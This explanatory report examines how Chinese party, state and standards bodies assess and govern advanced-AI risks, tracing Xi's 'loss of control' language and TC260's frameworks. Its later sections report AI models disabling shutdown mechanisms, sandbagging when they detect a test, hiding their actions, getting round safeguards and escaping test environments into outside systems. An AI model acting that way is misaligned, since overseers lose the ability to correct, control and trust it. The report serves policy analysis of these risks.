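# How the Chinese state assesses and mitigates national-security, public-safety and loss-of-control risks from advanced AI

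## Who deals with AI risk in China, and what do the official terms mean?

China governs the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) through Communist Party directives, ministry rules, technical standards and official guidance. It has no general AI law and no single agency in charge of AI risk. The first rules specific to AI covered recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, and aimed to stop the spread of politically sensitive or socially harmful material online, as Sheehan recounts in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024). Official texts later began to raise concerns about systems that help attackers or escape human control. They now often cover these risks and harmful content in the same document, sometimes using the same word for both.

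### Models, agents and open weights

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a developer sets by training the model on text, images and other data. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the agents built on them. The term has no agreed technical threshold, but on 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed one for export controls on frontier models. According to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, the controls would cover any model that has at least two trillion parameters, used at least 10^26 computing operations in training, or ranks in the top ten of a Chinese or international leaderboard. Because leaderboard rankings change as new models are released, the leaderboard test would continue to cover new leading models after the two fixed numbers became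 outdated.

An AI agent is a model with tools that let it run programs, open files or use websites. It plans a task in several steps and carries it out with little human help. Agents became a popular subject in China in early 2026, when OpenClaw, an agent that people could install themselves, spread quickly and the authorities began to issue warnings. WeChat users forwarded a *People's Daily* report on one of those warnings more than 100,000 times.

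A developer can keep a model's weights on its own servers and sell access, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their leading models, or publish the weights, as many Chinese developers do. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. Both approaches have safety problems, according to *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the latest edition of non-binding guidance from the national cybersecurity standards committee, known as TC260. Outsiders struggle to audit a closed model's safeguards, while users can weaken or remove those of an open-weight model, and its developer cannot patch every copy.

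### Anquan and shikong

*Anquan* (安全) is the ordinary Chinese word for both safety and security. It appears twice on the title page of TC260's framework, where the official English is "Cybersecurity" in the committee's name and "Safety" in the document's title.

Translating *anquan* as "safe" or "secure" can change what a sentence means. For years Chinese leaders have repeated that the country must ensure AI is *anquan*, reliable and controllable. With "safe", this means that engineers must build systems that do not malfunction or escape their operators, while with "secure" it means that the country must have technology that no foreign power can cut off or turn against it. Sheehan judged from the context that leaders long had national security and sovereign control in mind, and that concern about the systems themselves came later. The foreign ministry uses both words in English. ETV Bharat's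 *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that, in a single answer in September 2026, ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun spoke of the "bottom line of security" and of AI that is "safe, reliable and controllable". Some translators print both words, as in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.

Context does not always show which meaning of *anquan* is intended. Among the risks inherent in AI technology, TC260 lists both models that deceive their testers and foreign export controls that cut off supplies of chips and software. VOA's *US and China take different paths on super intelligence regulation* reports that the official idea of AI safety also includes keeping politically sensitive information from the public. A Chinese official who calls for AI *anquan* may therefore be concerned about loss of control, politically sensitive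 information or foreign export controls, and the word alone is weak evidence for any of them.

*Shikong* (失控), "loss of control", has a small sense and a large one. In the small sense, a particular agent or machine does something its operator did not want and cannot easily stop. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that a May 2026 policy from the internet regulator, the economic planner and the industry ministry lists "operational loss of control" among the risks of agents, and calls on developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. TC260 uses the same word for a warehouse robot whose malfunction causes other robots there to fail.

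In its broad sense, "loss of control" (*shikong*) means that humanity loses control of AI altogether. TC260 adopted "preventing loss of control" as a governing principle in the 2025 edition of its framework. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that an expert commentary on the regulator's website tied the principle to threats to human survival and to a scenario of "AI breaking loose". The principle kept its name in 2026, but the text under it now starts with misbehaving agents and mentions keeping AI under human control at all times only at the end. Because the same heading covers both software faults and threats to human survival, the number of times *shikong* appears in official documents would be a poor measure of how worried anyone is about extinction.

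### Who does what

The Party leadership and the State Council, China's cabinet, set policy direction together. In October 2026 they issued joint guidelines on industry and technology that include a call for monitoring, risk-warning and emergency-response systems for AI. VOA notes that such guidelines leave standards, enforcement and the duties of companies to government agencies. Party commissions link the top leaders to those agencies. Cai Qi, the fifth-ranking member of the Politburo Standing Committee and in effect Xi Jinping's chief of staff, holds positions in the national security and cyberspace commissions, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang oversees economic planning and science.

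Companies launching a chatbot deal mainly with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which answers to the cyberspace commission. A public-facing generative AI service must pass the CAC's security assessment and complete its filing process before release. Zhuang Rongwen, who has headed the CAC since 2018, is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department. Asia Society sees his dual role as a direct link between AI regulation and information control.

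Several economic ministries are also involved. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) handles industrial policy and technical standards, and it issued an early warning about OpenClaw through its vulnerability database on 5 February 2026. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planner, guides investment and computing infrastructure. The Ministry of Science and Technology funds research and has sometimes sent a vice minister to AI safety meetings abroad. The Ministry of Commerce controls exports, and the Ministry of Foreign Affairs represents China in international talks.

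The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, enforces network-security rules on companies and pursues cybercrime. The Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service, has become surprisingly public about AI risk. In March 2026 it published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" for users of OpenClaw. In September its minister, Chen Yixin, called for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks to be created quickly, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). The army monitors military uses of AI through its own chain of command.

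All of these are organs of the Party or the state. Around them sit state-linked technical bodies with more expertise and less power to compel anyone:

- TC260 writes most of China's AI safety standards. Its chairman, Wang Jingtao, is also a deputy director of the CAC, according to an agenda from SESEC (2026), a European project that follows Chinese standards.
- CNCERT, the national computer emergency centre, warns of vulnerabilities and attacks. It organised the drafting of the 2025 framework.
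- The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a research institute under MIIT that also tests models.
- The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of existing institutes, CAICT among them, and does no testing of its own.

Concordia AI belongs to neither group. *AI Policy in China* (Ng, 2024) describes it as a Beijing-based social enterprise, and it also works from Singapore. Its newsletter, AI Safety in China, is among the most detailed English sources on Chinese policy, but its staff also take part in the policy work they report on. The newsletter disclosed in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* that TC260 admitted Concordia to its new working group on AI in spring 2026.

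### Which documents bind

Foreign accounts often quote a speech, a standard and a regulation as if they were interchangeable. In order of legal force, from strongest to weakest, the main kinds are these:

| Kind of document | Legal force | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Binds everyone; local rules must yield to it | None for AI as a whole |
| Departmental measures | Bind the companies they cover | Measures on AI companions, from the CAC and four other agencies (April 2026) |
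| Mandatory standard (GB) | Binds, in technical detail | Basic security requirements for agent applications (in drafting) |
| Recommended standard (GB/T) | Advisory, unless a rule or regulator relies on it | Guidelines on AI users' personal information (proposed) |
| Policy opinion or guidelines | Set tasks for officials and industry; enforcement needs other rules | The May 2026 policy on agents |
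| Technical guidance | Voluntary | TC260's framework and practice guides |
| Speech | None | Xi's statement in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control" |

Some texts with little legal force carry a lot of political weight. A speech by Xi does not bind developers, but every ministry in the table's upper rows has to take account of it. The Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030 works similarly. *China's AI Policies*, a draft survey by Jernite, Chen and colleagues, describes it as binding on government bodies across the country.

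China may not pass a general AI law for some time. Three groups of legal scholars have published proposals for one, but two state media articles in April 2026 argued against passing such a law now because it would be too rigid for a fast-changing technology.

Voluntary guidance can matter to a company before it becomes law. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in an interview in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that the 2026 framework is not mandatory but gives regulators a yardstick for judging companies. Guidance also tends to develop into firmer requirements. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the first framework, released in 2024, as a toolbox whose main value was in preparing for detailed rules. Four months after that framework's release, TC260 published a plan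 for the standards it intended to write to put the framework into practice.

AI agents show how quickly this process can move. MIIT's database, CNCERT and the Ministry of State Security issued warnings about OpenClaw in February and March 2026, and TC260 followed with a draft practice guide on installing and running it. By early April, TC260 was considering a mandatory standard for agent applications, which the CAC had proposed and the state-owned operator China Mobile was leading the drafting of. Work on agent standards was already under way, so OpenClaw did not prompt all of this. SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* records objections that "intelligent agent" lacks a clear definition and that binding rules at this stage could hold back innovation.

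Sometimes regulators issue a rule before the standard that supplies its details. The CAC published draft measures on AI companions in December 2025 and the final text in April 2026. The mandatory standard meant to accompany them now needs heavy revision to match the final text, and its drafters expect approval for publication only in April 2027, nine months after the measures took effect.

### TC260's working group on AI

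Much of this drafting now passes through TC260's Working Group 9, which was announced on 20 March 2026. AI Safety in China calls it the "AI Safety" group and SESEC calls it the "AI Security" group, both translating the same word, *anquan*. Until then, TC260 had handled AI mainly in a special group for emerging technologies, which also covered quantum computing and other subjects.

Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which does research on frontier risk, chairs the new group. The four vice-chairs are Zhang Zhen of CNCERT, the regulator's emergency centre; Wei Kai of CAICT, the industry ministry's institute; Sheng Xiaobao of the Third Research Institute of the Ministry of Public Security, the police ministry; and Hou Yuanwei of the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center.

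SESEC counted 89 member organisations at the start, including the Chinese arms of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Dell and Siemens. More than 350 people from over 200 organisations attended the second plenary, in Shanghai on 12 and 13 May, and discussed 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026).

At the first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for exploring ways for countries to recognise each other's test results. Four days later, TC260 published more practical priorities: grading the risk of AI applications, assessing developers' security capability, companion services, agents, guardrails, and data protection. The list does not include loss of control in the broad sense or help with weapons, though work on agents and guardrails could be relevant to both.

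### Divided authority

Nobody in this system has the job of deciding whether a new frontier model is too dangerous. Asia Society calls this an "expertise-authority gap" and sees a version of it in Washington too. In China, CAICT or the Shanghai AI Laboratory may be able to assess a model, but neither can set national-security priorities, and they appear to lack the working ties to police and biosecurity experts needed for classified testing. The foreign ministry can negotiate, but it has neither the technical staff nor the rank to direct the CAC, the NDRC or the army. Asia Society attributes this partly to design, since Xi has balanced the portfolios of senior leaders and has not placed all of AI under one chain of command.

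The make-up of delegations fits that account. According to Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, the foreign ministry led officials from the science ministry, the NDRC, the CAC, MIIT and the Party's foreign affairs commission at the 2024 talks with the United States. The list does not include the police, the intelligence service or the army.

Work on AI standards also overlaps. MIIT set up an AI standards committee at the end of 2024, and within a year it had more than 800 member organisations. Its secretary-general is Wei Kai, a CAICT official who is also a vice-chair of TC260's group. The market regulator already had an AI standards committee with over 80 standards, and SESEC expects the two committees may compete. Shared personnel may reduce the rivalry, but developers still have three committees to follow.

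Sheehan is less troubled by the fragmentation. In ChinaTalk's July 2026 conversation *China’s Mythos Moment*, he calls bureaucratic competition in China "inevitable and permanent" but points out that model releases go through a single channel. The developer runs tests, submits the results to the CAC and gives it access to the model, whereas American officials had spent months arguing over who was in charge. A single channel is an advantage, particularly when time is short, but by his own account the great majority of the testing concerns political and social content, and the required tests do not cover hacking ability. He expects the CAC to add cyber tests to the existing procedure, and saw an early sign of this that month, when the regulator's campaign against abuses in AI applications led the developer MiniMax to add safeguards against generating malicious code.

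## How did loss of control become a concern of China's leaders, and how high does it rank?

China's leaders, to whom the CAC answers, now warn publicly that people could lose control of AI. Xi Jinping is first known to have used the phrase "loss of control" (*shikong*) about AI on 17 July 2026. He had used it about new technology in general that January. Most of the earlier Chinese statements that foreign commentators often quote as evidence of the same concern were about other subjects, such as supervision, competition between countries or public safety.

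In July 2023 Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that AI must not turn into a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to press a stop button at critical moments. Both remarks appear in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of Chinese statements compiled by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that campaigns against building superhuman AI. Zhang was addressing foreign governments, and nearly three years passed before China's top leaders said anything similar in public.

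### From supervision to *shikong*

The Party leadership took up AI safety in July 2024 at the Third Plenum, a meeting of the Central Committee that sets long-term policy. Its resolution called for "instituting oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI". According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, a review of that year, the meeting treated AI safety as a matter of national security and public safety, alongside cybersecurity, biological security and natural disasters. Ng recounts that official study materials co-edited by Xi told officials to prevent risks before they arise and keep them as small as possible. These statements show that the leaders wanted AI to be supervised, but don't specify which dangers worried them.

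Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang used stronger language at Davos on 21 January 2025. He called unchecked competition between countries over AI a "gray rhino", a Chinese policy term for a threat that is highly probable but neglected. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) points out that top officials rarely apply the label to a specific risk, and that in finance its use has coincided with government action. Ding also argued that safety helps development, comparing it to the brakes of a car, which let a driver accelerate with confidence. Neither image referred to humans losing control of AI.

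In February 2025 a Politburo session on public safety grouped AI risks with industrial accidents, food and drug safety and disaster prevention. On 25 April the Politburo held its first session on AI since 2018. Xi said there that AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges", a phrase the government had not used about AI before. He asked for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks early and respond to emergencies. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* calls this one of the most specific discussions of safety mechanisms in a high-level document up to that time. Much of the session covered other topics, including chips, basic research and industrial uses, and the published summary did not single out generative AI or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work.

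Concordia AI also sees a hint of concern about loss of control in an essay that the state security minister, Chen Yixin, published ten days before the session. The hint is faint, because the evidence is his use of an old slogan, "safe, reliable and controllable".

Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo at its April session, is an expert in computer vision who had rarely discussed large language models in public. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that three months later, at the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, he warned that AI which repeatedly improves itself could escape control. It is not known whether he gave the Politburo the same warning.

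### January or July 2026?

On 30 January 2026 the Politburo met to study "future industries". The official news agency, Xinhua, published a summary the next day in which Xi asked officials only to "guard against related risks". CSIS provides the summary in Chinese and English as *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十四次集体学习时强调* (2026). In June the Party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, printed the full speech as Xi's *前瞻布局和发展未来产业* (2026). In the longer version of that sentence, Xi called for monitoring, warning and emergency-response systems, and for officials to prepare for new risks such as "loss of control of technology" (技术失控), breaches of ethics and misuse of data.

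Xi was referring to technology in several industries, not AI in particular. His *Forward-Looking Planning and Development of Future Industries* (2026), an English translation of the speech, lists them: quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and fusion energy, brain-computer interfaces, embodied intelligence and sixth-generation mobile networks. Embodied intelligence, meaning AI in robots and other machines, is the clearest case of AI on the list. Loss of control of technology would include an engineered microbe spreading out of a factory as well as a robot that people could no longer control.

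Premier Li Qiang used nearly the same words at the World Economic Forum's summer meeting in Dalian on 24 June 2026. He warned of "increasingly prominent risks of losing control of technology and ethical lapses", and of serious consequences if governance fell behind. The Star's *Li* (2026) presented this as a warning about frontier technology such as AI, and Li had just been talking about AI. But his two risks match the first two on Xi's January list, in the same order, and *Qiushi* had printed that list weeks before. Li was probably repeating an approved phrase rather than adding a view of his own.

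Xi removed the ambiguity on 17 July, when he opened the World AI Conference in person for the first time. Near the end of his speech, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), he said that the faster AI advances, the more promptly measures to prevent loss of control (防范失控) must improve. The official English version reads "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The subject of the Chinese sentence is AI technology, so this time "loss of control" cannot refer to fusion or biology.

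Of the two dates in circulation, January is therefore right for Xi's first known warning about technology in general, and July for his first known warning about AI. Arcesati draws the same distinction in *Forum*, a discussion that Stanford University's DigiChina project organised after the speech.

The word "known" matters because outsiders usually see only summaries of what Xi tells the Politburo. The January summary left out the words at issue, which became public only because *Qiushi* later printed the speech. Xi could have said something similar in April 2025 without outsiders hearing of it. A similar but smaller omission occurred in July. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), a summary issued the same day, keeps his call for AI to be "always under human control" but drops the sentence about loss of control, perhaps because the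 ministry's drafters thought one sentence covered both. A date based only on summaries is therefore unreliable.

Soon after, on 1 September, Wang Lihong of the CAC spoke about AI risk. On 10 September, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2026) reported that China's AI regulator had flagged both loss of control and risks at the intersection of AI and biology.

### What the leaders mean by control

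MIRI summarises the July speech as a warning that AI could escape human control. On this reading, Xi shares the fear, common among Western safety researchers, that a capable model might pursue its own goals and resist correction. MIRI's quotation is accurate but omits words about developing AI for good and making regulation precise, which makes the warning seem more central to the sentence than it was.

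Arcesati, who heads the technology programme at the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin, is more cautious. She notes that "controllable" in Chinese AI policy has variously meant political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology. She takes *shikong* to mean roughly that AI systems go wrong, and thinks it unclear whether the leaders worry about alignment, the problem of getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intend. She also points to an essay that appeared in the Party's main theoretical journal the day before the speech. In that essay, human control had a broad meaning: people keep their own judgement and power in a world full of AI. A country could lose that kind of control even if every AI system worked as designed.

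Her best clue for the more alarming reading is that Xi asked countries to take seriously the "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险) of AI. *Neisheng*, translated here as "inherent", literally means "arising from within", so it could refer to flaws in the models themselves rather than harm from how people use them. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, writing in the same forum, was also struck by how prominent the phrase was. Leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks on AI or mention it only out of duty, Lu writes, and Xi had already given it more attention at a national science conference a few days earlier.

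Inherent and derivative (or "secondary") risks are two of the three classes in the framework of TC260, a Chinese standards committee, so Xi was using the committee's vocabulary. The inherent class covers both foreign export controls and deceptive models, so his use of "inherent" does not show which of them he had in mind.

The second of the four points in Xi's speech has "secure and controllable" in its heading, and under it he asked that AI stay under the control of *renlei*, humankind. That would be an odd word to choose if he meant the Chinese state's authority over its companies or independence from foreign suppliers. He also listed abuse and malicious use separately from keeping AI under human control, which suggests that he did not regard misuse as the whole problem. So the narrowest political reading of the slogan does not fit this speech, though it fits many older uses. But Xi also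 had national interest in mind, and ended the same point by attacking countries that stretch the idea of national security in AI.

The speech gives even less support to the idea that Xi fears machines with goals of their own. He asked how people should live with machines that have begun to think, but he did not mention deception, resistance to shutdown, superintelligence or extinction. In January he had applied *shikong* to a list of industries that included hydrogen energy, where the term cannot refer to a machine's goals. On both occasions he proposed monitoring, early warning and emergency response, which would suit a chemical leak as well as an AI model that operators cannot control. TC260's 2025 framework also uses "loss of control" for the spread of knowledge about weapons, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

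Judging by his words, Xi seems to believe that people might fail to keep AI under control and should have countermeasures ready. He has not said why they might fail.

His first point in July, a call for openness and open source, is also hard to reconcile with deep fear of the models, because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. In Zhang, Zakaria and colleagues' *Kimi and Xi*, a ChinaTalk podcast recorded that week, Jordan Schneider and Aqib Zakaria explain the combination of openness and concern about risk by suggesting that Beijing sees AI as a normal technology. Zakaria compares it to the internet, which a government can want everywhere and still want to protect with good cybersecurity. Schneider adds that Beijing could change its mind quickly after a real scare. This explanation fits more of the speech than the others do. The only sentence it doesn't fit well is the one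 on loss of control, since few governments talk that way about a normal technology.

Lu suggests that the new language reflects China's progress in AI and its wish to lead on AI governance, and has little to do with what leaders privately fear. While Chinese models lagged behind, officials could treat the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem and concentrate on regulating applications. Now that the models are near the frontier, China has to show that it takes other countries' worries seriously if it wants to lead. Lu leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic.

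China's leaders have adopted the term "loss of control" without the explanations that usually come with it, though Chinese scholars have described the risks more plainly. Lu Chuanying, an international relations scholar at Tongji University, argued in a Party-run journal in February 2025 that existential risk from AI belongs on the national security agenda. Later that year Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, cited scientists' warnings about superintelligence when he proposed that the State Council should have the power to suspend dangerous AI projects. In the podcast *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026, Xi's AI Speech* (2026), the two analysts describe China's safety community as moving from bias and deepfakes towards weapons of mass destruction and loss of control.

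### How high the risk ranks

Chinese leaders have published no ranking of AI risks. In July, Xi listed safety second of four points, after innovation and before cultural diversity and global governance. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, expects stricter pre-release testing to follow, but no retreat from competition or open source. State-linked advisers have ranked the risks, most clearly in two reports published a year apart.

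CAICT published the first on 24 November 2025. Its president, Yu Xiaohui, lectured the Politburo at the January session two months later. CAICT's method weighs how severe the harm from each risk would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology behind it is. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes the results. CAICT gave high priority to severe and likely risks that current systems already show, but gave no examples. It gave medium priority to data leaks from chatbots in certain industries, which do relatively little harm but are likely and involve mature technology. It rated self-awareness and loss of control in AGI medium-to-low, judging the possible harm very high but the near-term likelihood low and the technology immature. Its low priorities included applications still at the proof-of-concept stage.

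CAICT's scoring method explains why it ranked a possible catastrophe below a data leak. Likelihood and technological maturity both depend largely on how near a risk is, so a distant danger scores low on both, while severity counts only once. Multiplying severity by likelihood, as an insurer would, could have reversed the order. The ranking is therefore best read as a list of what officials should work on now. CAICT still asked for long-term monitoring of loss of control and technical preparation for it, but its practical effort went into testing whether coding models would help attackers.

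The ranking also depends on when it was made. In summer 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had got around controls and affected real infrastructure, and Anthropic reported that models had reached outside systems from badly configured test environments. CAICT ranked loss of control lower because it considered the risk unlikely and the technology immature, so incidents like these should raise the ranking.

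Both incidents appear in the second report, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026). The World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, published it in November. Zeng Yi directs an AI safety institute in Beijing, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh is at the University of Cambridge. Their contributors include staff from CAICT, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent, as well as foreign researchers. They state that it represents no country's position.

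They sort risks into five areas by type of harm and judge each using model safety tests, incident records and expert opinion. They rate three areas as the most pressing: misuse and crime, the integrity of information, and failures in critical systems such as hospitals and power grids. The fourth area, effects on jobs, education and thinking, builds up slowly. The fifth, catastrophic and existential risk, includes loss of control over highly autonomous systems, along with deception, self-replication and the spread of dangerous capabilities. They find that some actual harm is emerging in this area and that the consequences could be severe, but that nobody yet understands well what would trigger a catastrophe. They call for forward-looking assessment.

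This order partly reflects the available evidence. One of the main sources is a monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which collects media reports of AI incidents and hazards. It recorded about 2,700 in 2024, 4,600 in 2025, and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026. Fraud and deepfakes are common in such records, but a catastrophe that has never happened cannot appear in them. The paper itself warns that more records do not necessarily mean more incidents.

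To decide what should be done, they use two questions instead of the five areas. The first is how urgent the risk is, which depends on how much harm is already happening, how fast it spreads and how long there is to step in. The second is how far the harm could reach, how long it would last and whether anyone could undo it. The answers are qualitative, with no numerical thresholds, and lead to four kinds of response.

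| Urgency | Possible consequences | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| High | Fairly local | Respond quickly and stop the harm spreading |
| Lower, with harm building up over time | Widespread | Monitor for years and adjust how people use AI |
| High | Widespread and hard to reverse | Test before deployment and keep the means to intervene afterwards |
| Lower | Local and easy to correct | Manage routinely and review from time to time |

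Risks from the same area can fall into different rows, and can move between rows as capabilities spread or safeguards improve. A model that might escape control could belong in the third row, which has the strictest requirements: tests for dangerous capabilities before deployment, thresholds set in advance, and ways for people to take over, roll back or shut down the system. A risk that ranks below fraud as a present problem can therefore still face tighter restrictions than fraud does. CAICT's single scale doesn't allow for this, because a low priority there means the risk is dealt with later.

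Zeng did not put extinction first in the conference's 2026 report, although he has said publicly that there is no practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough. The 2025 report, which he also led with Ó hÉigeartaigh, had warned of risks to "even human survival". Concordia AI noted at the time that the official accounts of the main sessions barely mentioned AI, and concluded that experts rather than top leaders were behind the interest in frontier risk. The 2026 report gives everyday harms more room but still urges caution about superintelligence. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh write that nobody has rigorous scientific guarantees that it would stay controllable. Until there is adequate evidence of safety, they want caution in deployment and in research and development that could lead to it. Xi did not call for such restraint in July, when his first point was that countries should seize a "rare,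 historic opportunity" to innovate.

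## What do the three AI Safety Governance Frameworks say about catastrophic risk?

The fullest official explanation of why people might lose control of AI comes from TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, which has published a new edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. The first edition described AI escaping human control as a future possibility. The third, published on 14 September 2026, says that some models have already refused to shut down or misled their testers. The framework also covers the risk of AI helping people who seek nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. It is voluntary, so its effect depends on how regulators and the writers of later standards use it.

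### How TC260 writes the framework

TC260 brings in research institutes, universities and companies to draft the frameworks, under the guidance of the CAC, the internet regulator. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names two of the institutes behind the latest edition, the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own data and technology centre. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, counts 26 participating organisations. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that Alibaba and Huawei appear in the acknowledgements of the 2025 edition. Companies therefore help write guidance that regulators may later apply to them. This should make the guidance more workable, but it also gives companies a chance to keep out requirements they dislike.

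State media tend to credit the framework to the government. Lin (2025), in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, says the Chinese government drafted the second edition with outside help, and China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) says the government issued the third. Geopolitechs sees the yearly updates as the CAC's way of keeping its influence over AI policy by using TC260's technical expertise.

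All three editions follow much the same structure. They classify risks, propose technical countermeasures for each class, add wider governance measures, and end with guidelines for people who build, run and use AI. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), for example, classifies the danger that AI could help a non-expert make a chemical weapon as an application risk, because the harm comes from what someone does with the system. Its technical countermeasures for this risk are to keep sensitive weapons data out of training, remove features that people might abuse, and trace what customers use the system for. It then gives separate guidelines for developers, service providers, users in important sectors and the general public.

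Later editions kept this structure and filled it in:

| Edition | Risk classes | Grading of risk | How the guidelines are arranged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 9 September 2024 | Inherent and application | An idea only | By who is responsible |
| 2.0, 15 September 2025 | Adds derivative risks, such as job losses | Five levels, based on three factors | By stage in an AI system's life |
| 3.0, 14 September 2026 | Same three, with separate headings for agents and robots | Five levels, with details left to each sector | By stage, plus an appendix on agents |

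The duties in the 2026 edition fall mostly on companies. According to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), companies should build safety into every stage of a product, from design to withdrawal. Government agencies write the rules and standards and monitor developments. Industry associations share information about incidents and collect examples of good practice, some of which may become standards.

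### Loss of control from 2024 to 2026

The 2024 edition listed loss of control in the broad sense last, in a group of ethical risks, after discrimination and disruption of the traditional social order. Under a heading about AI becoming uncontrollable "in the future", TC260 described AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and tries to take control from people. The official English version says there is such a risk, while the Chinese version says only that the risk cannot be ruled out (不排除).

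AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, judged that China's first AI Safety Governance Framework gave substantial attention to frontier risks. But the framework's passage on these risks is only one sentence long and gives no cause beyond the rapid development of the technology. Elsewhere, the framework uses "loss of control" more narrowly, for systems in finance, energy or transport that fail because of attacks or improper use.

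In 2025 TC260 added a sudden leap in AI's intelligence as a possible cause of catastrophe. If AI improves gradually, regulators can watch for warning signs and tighten the guidance each September, but a sudden leap could come between two editions.

The same edition introduced the principle of preventing loss of control. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory called this a "major leap" in governance, according to China Daily, because it added the aim of keeping technology under human control to that of preventing particular risks. Human control is the first principle in a new appendix on trustworthy AI, under which people should keep the final decision at critical stages. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in a commentary that the framework had brought existential risks into policy. Sheehan and Singer find such commentaries useful for seeing how influential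 scholars read the text, but an imperfect guide to what regulators will do.

In the 2026 preface, TC260 goes further and observes that AI already shows signs of "self-acceleration", meaning that models learn and optimise on their own and improve themselves recursively, so that each model helps to produce a better one. This is one way the sudden leap described in the 2025 framework could happen. TC260 asks whether the speed and direction of progress will go beyond what people can foresee and control. In response, the preface calls only for attention and vigilance.

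In the 2024 framework's statement of principles, TC260 promised timely measures against risks to national security, the public interest and people's rights. The 2026 statement adds risks to human survival and development, and calls for work on shared international norms for catastrophic risk. It still makes innovation the first priority.

The biggest change is in the list of risks inherent in models, where TC260 now warns that a model may break rules to complete a task. It might obtain permissions or resources without authorisation, get round safeguards, deceive evaluators, hide its abilities or refuse instructions. A box gives cases from industry reports. Some models responded to a shutdown instruction by changing or disabling the shutdown mechanism and carrying on with their task. Some recognised that they were being tested, then deliberately did worse or concealed what they had done. Others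 broke out of isolated test environments into real outside systems to improve their scores.

TC260 does not name the models or their developers. The last case closely resembles what OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in summer 2026, so the drafters probably relied in part on American companies' reports about their own models. Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* reports that Wang Lihong of the CAC warned about the same behaviour on 1 September, two weeks before the new edition came out.

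This explanation of how control might fail is more useful than the one from 2024, which involved self-awareness and a desire for power, traits nobody knows how to measure. The new explanation requires only that a model pursue its assigned task too single-mindedly, which testers can look for. It is also closer than anything in Xi's speeches to Western safety researchers' concern that a model might resist correction.

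Loss of control now appears in all three of TC260's risk classes. Models that deceive testers are an inherent risk, and agents that launch cyberattacks without instructions are an application risk. AI that escapes human control altogether is a derivative risk, a class that also covers effects on society, culture and the environment. A reader could still conclude that TC260 has reduced loss of control to a software problem. In the official English text, the appendix on managing agents runs to about 14 pages, while the derivative risks take up about three and the countermeasures to them another three.

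The longest sections cover the risks the drafters have practical advice about, which may not be the risks that worry them most. The preface's warning about technology outrunning human control covers much more than faulty agents, and the reference to human survival was not in the 2024 principles. TC260 seems to have become more worried about humans losing control of AI in general, while also giving much more specific advice about faulty agents.

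### Weapons knowledge

TC260's 2024 edition treated weapons as a problem of misuse. It said AI could greatly reduce the skill a non-expert needs to design, make, obtain or use missiles and nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The same item covered cyber weapons, such as tools that automatically find and exploit vulnerabilities in many targets.

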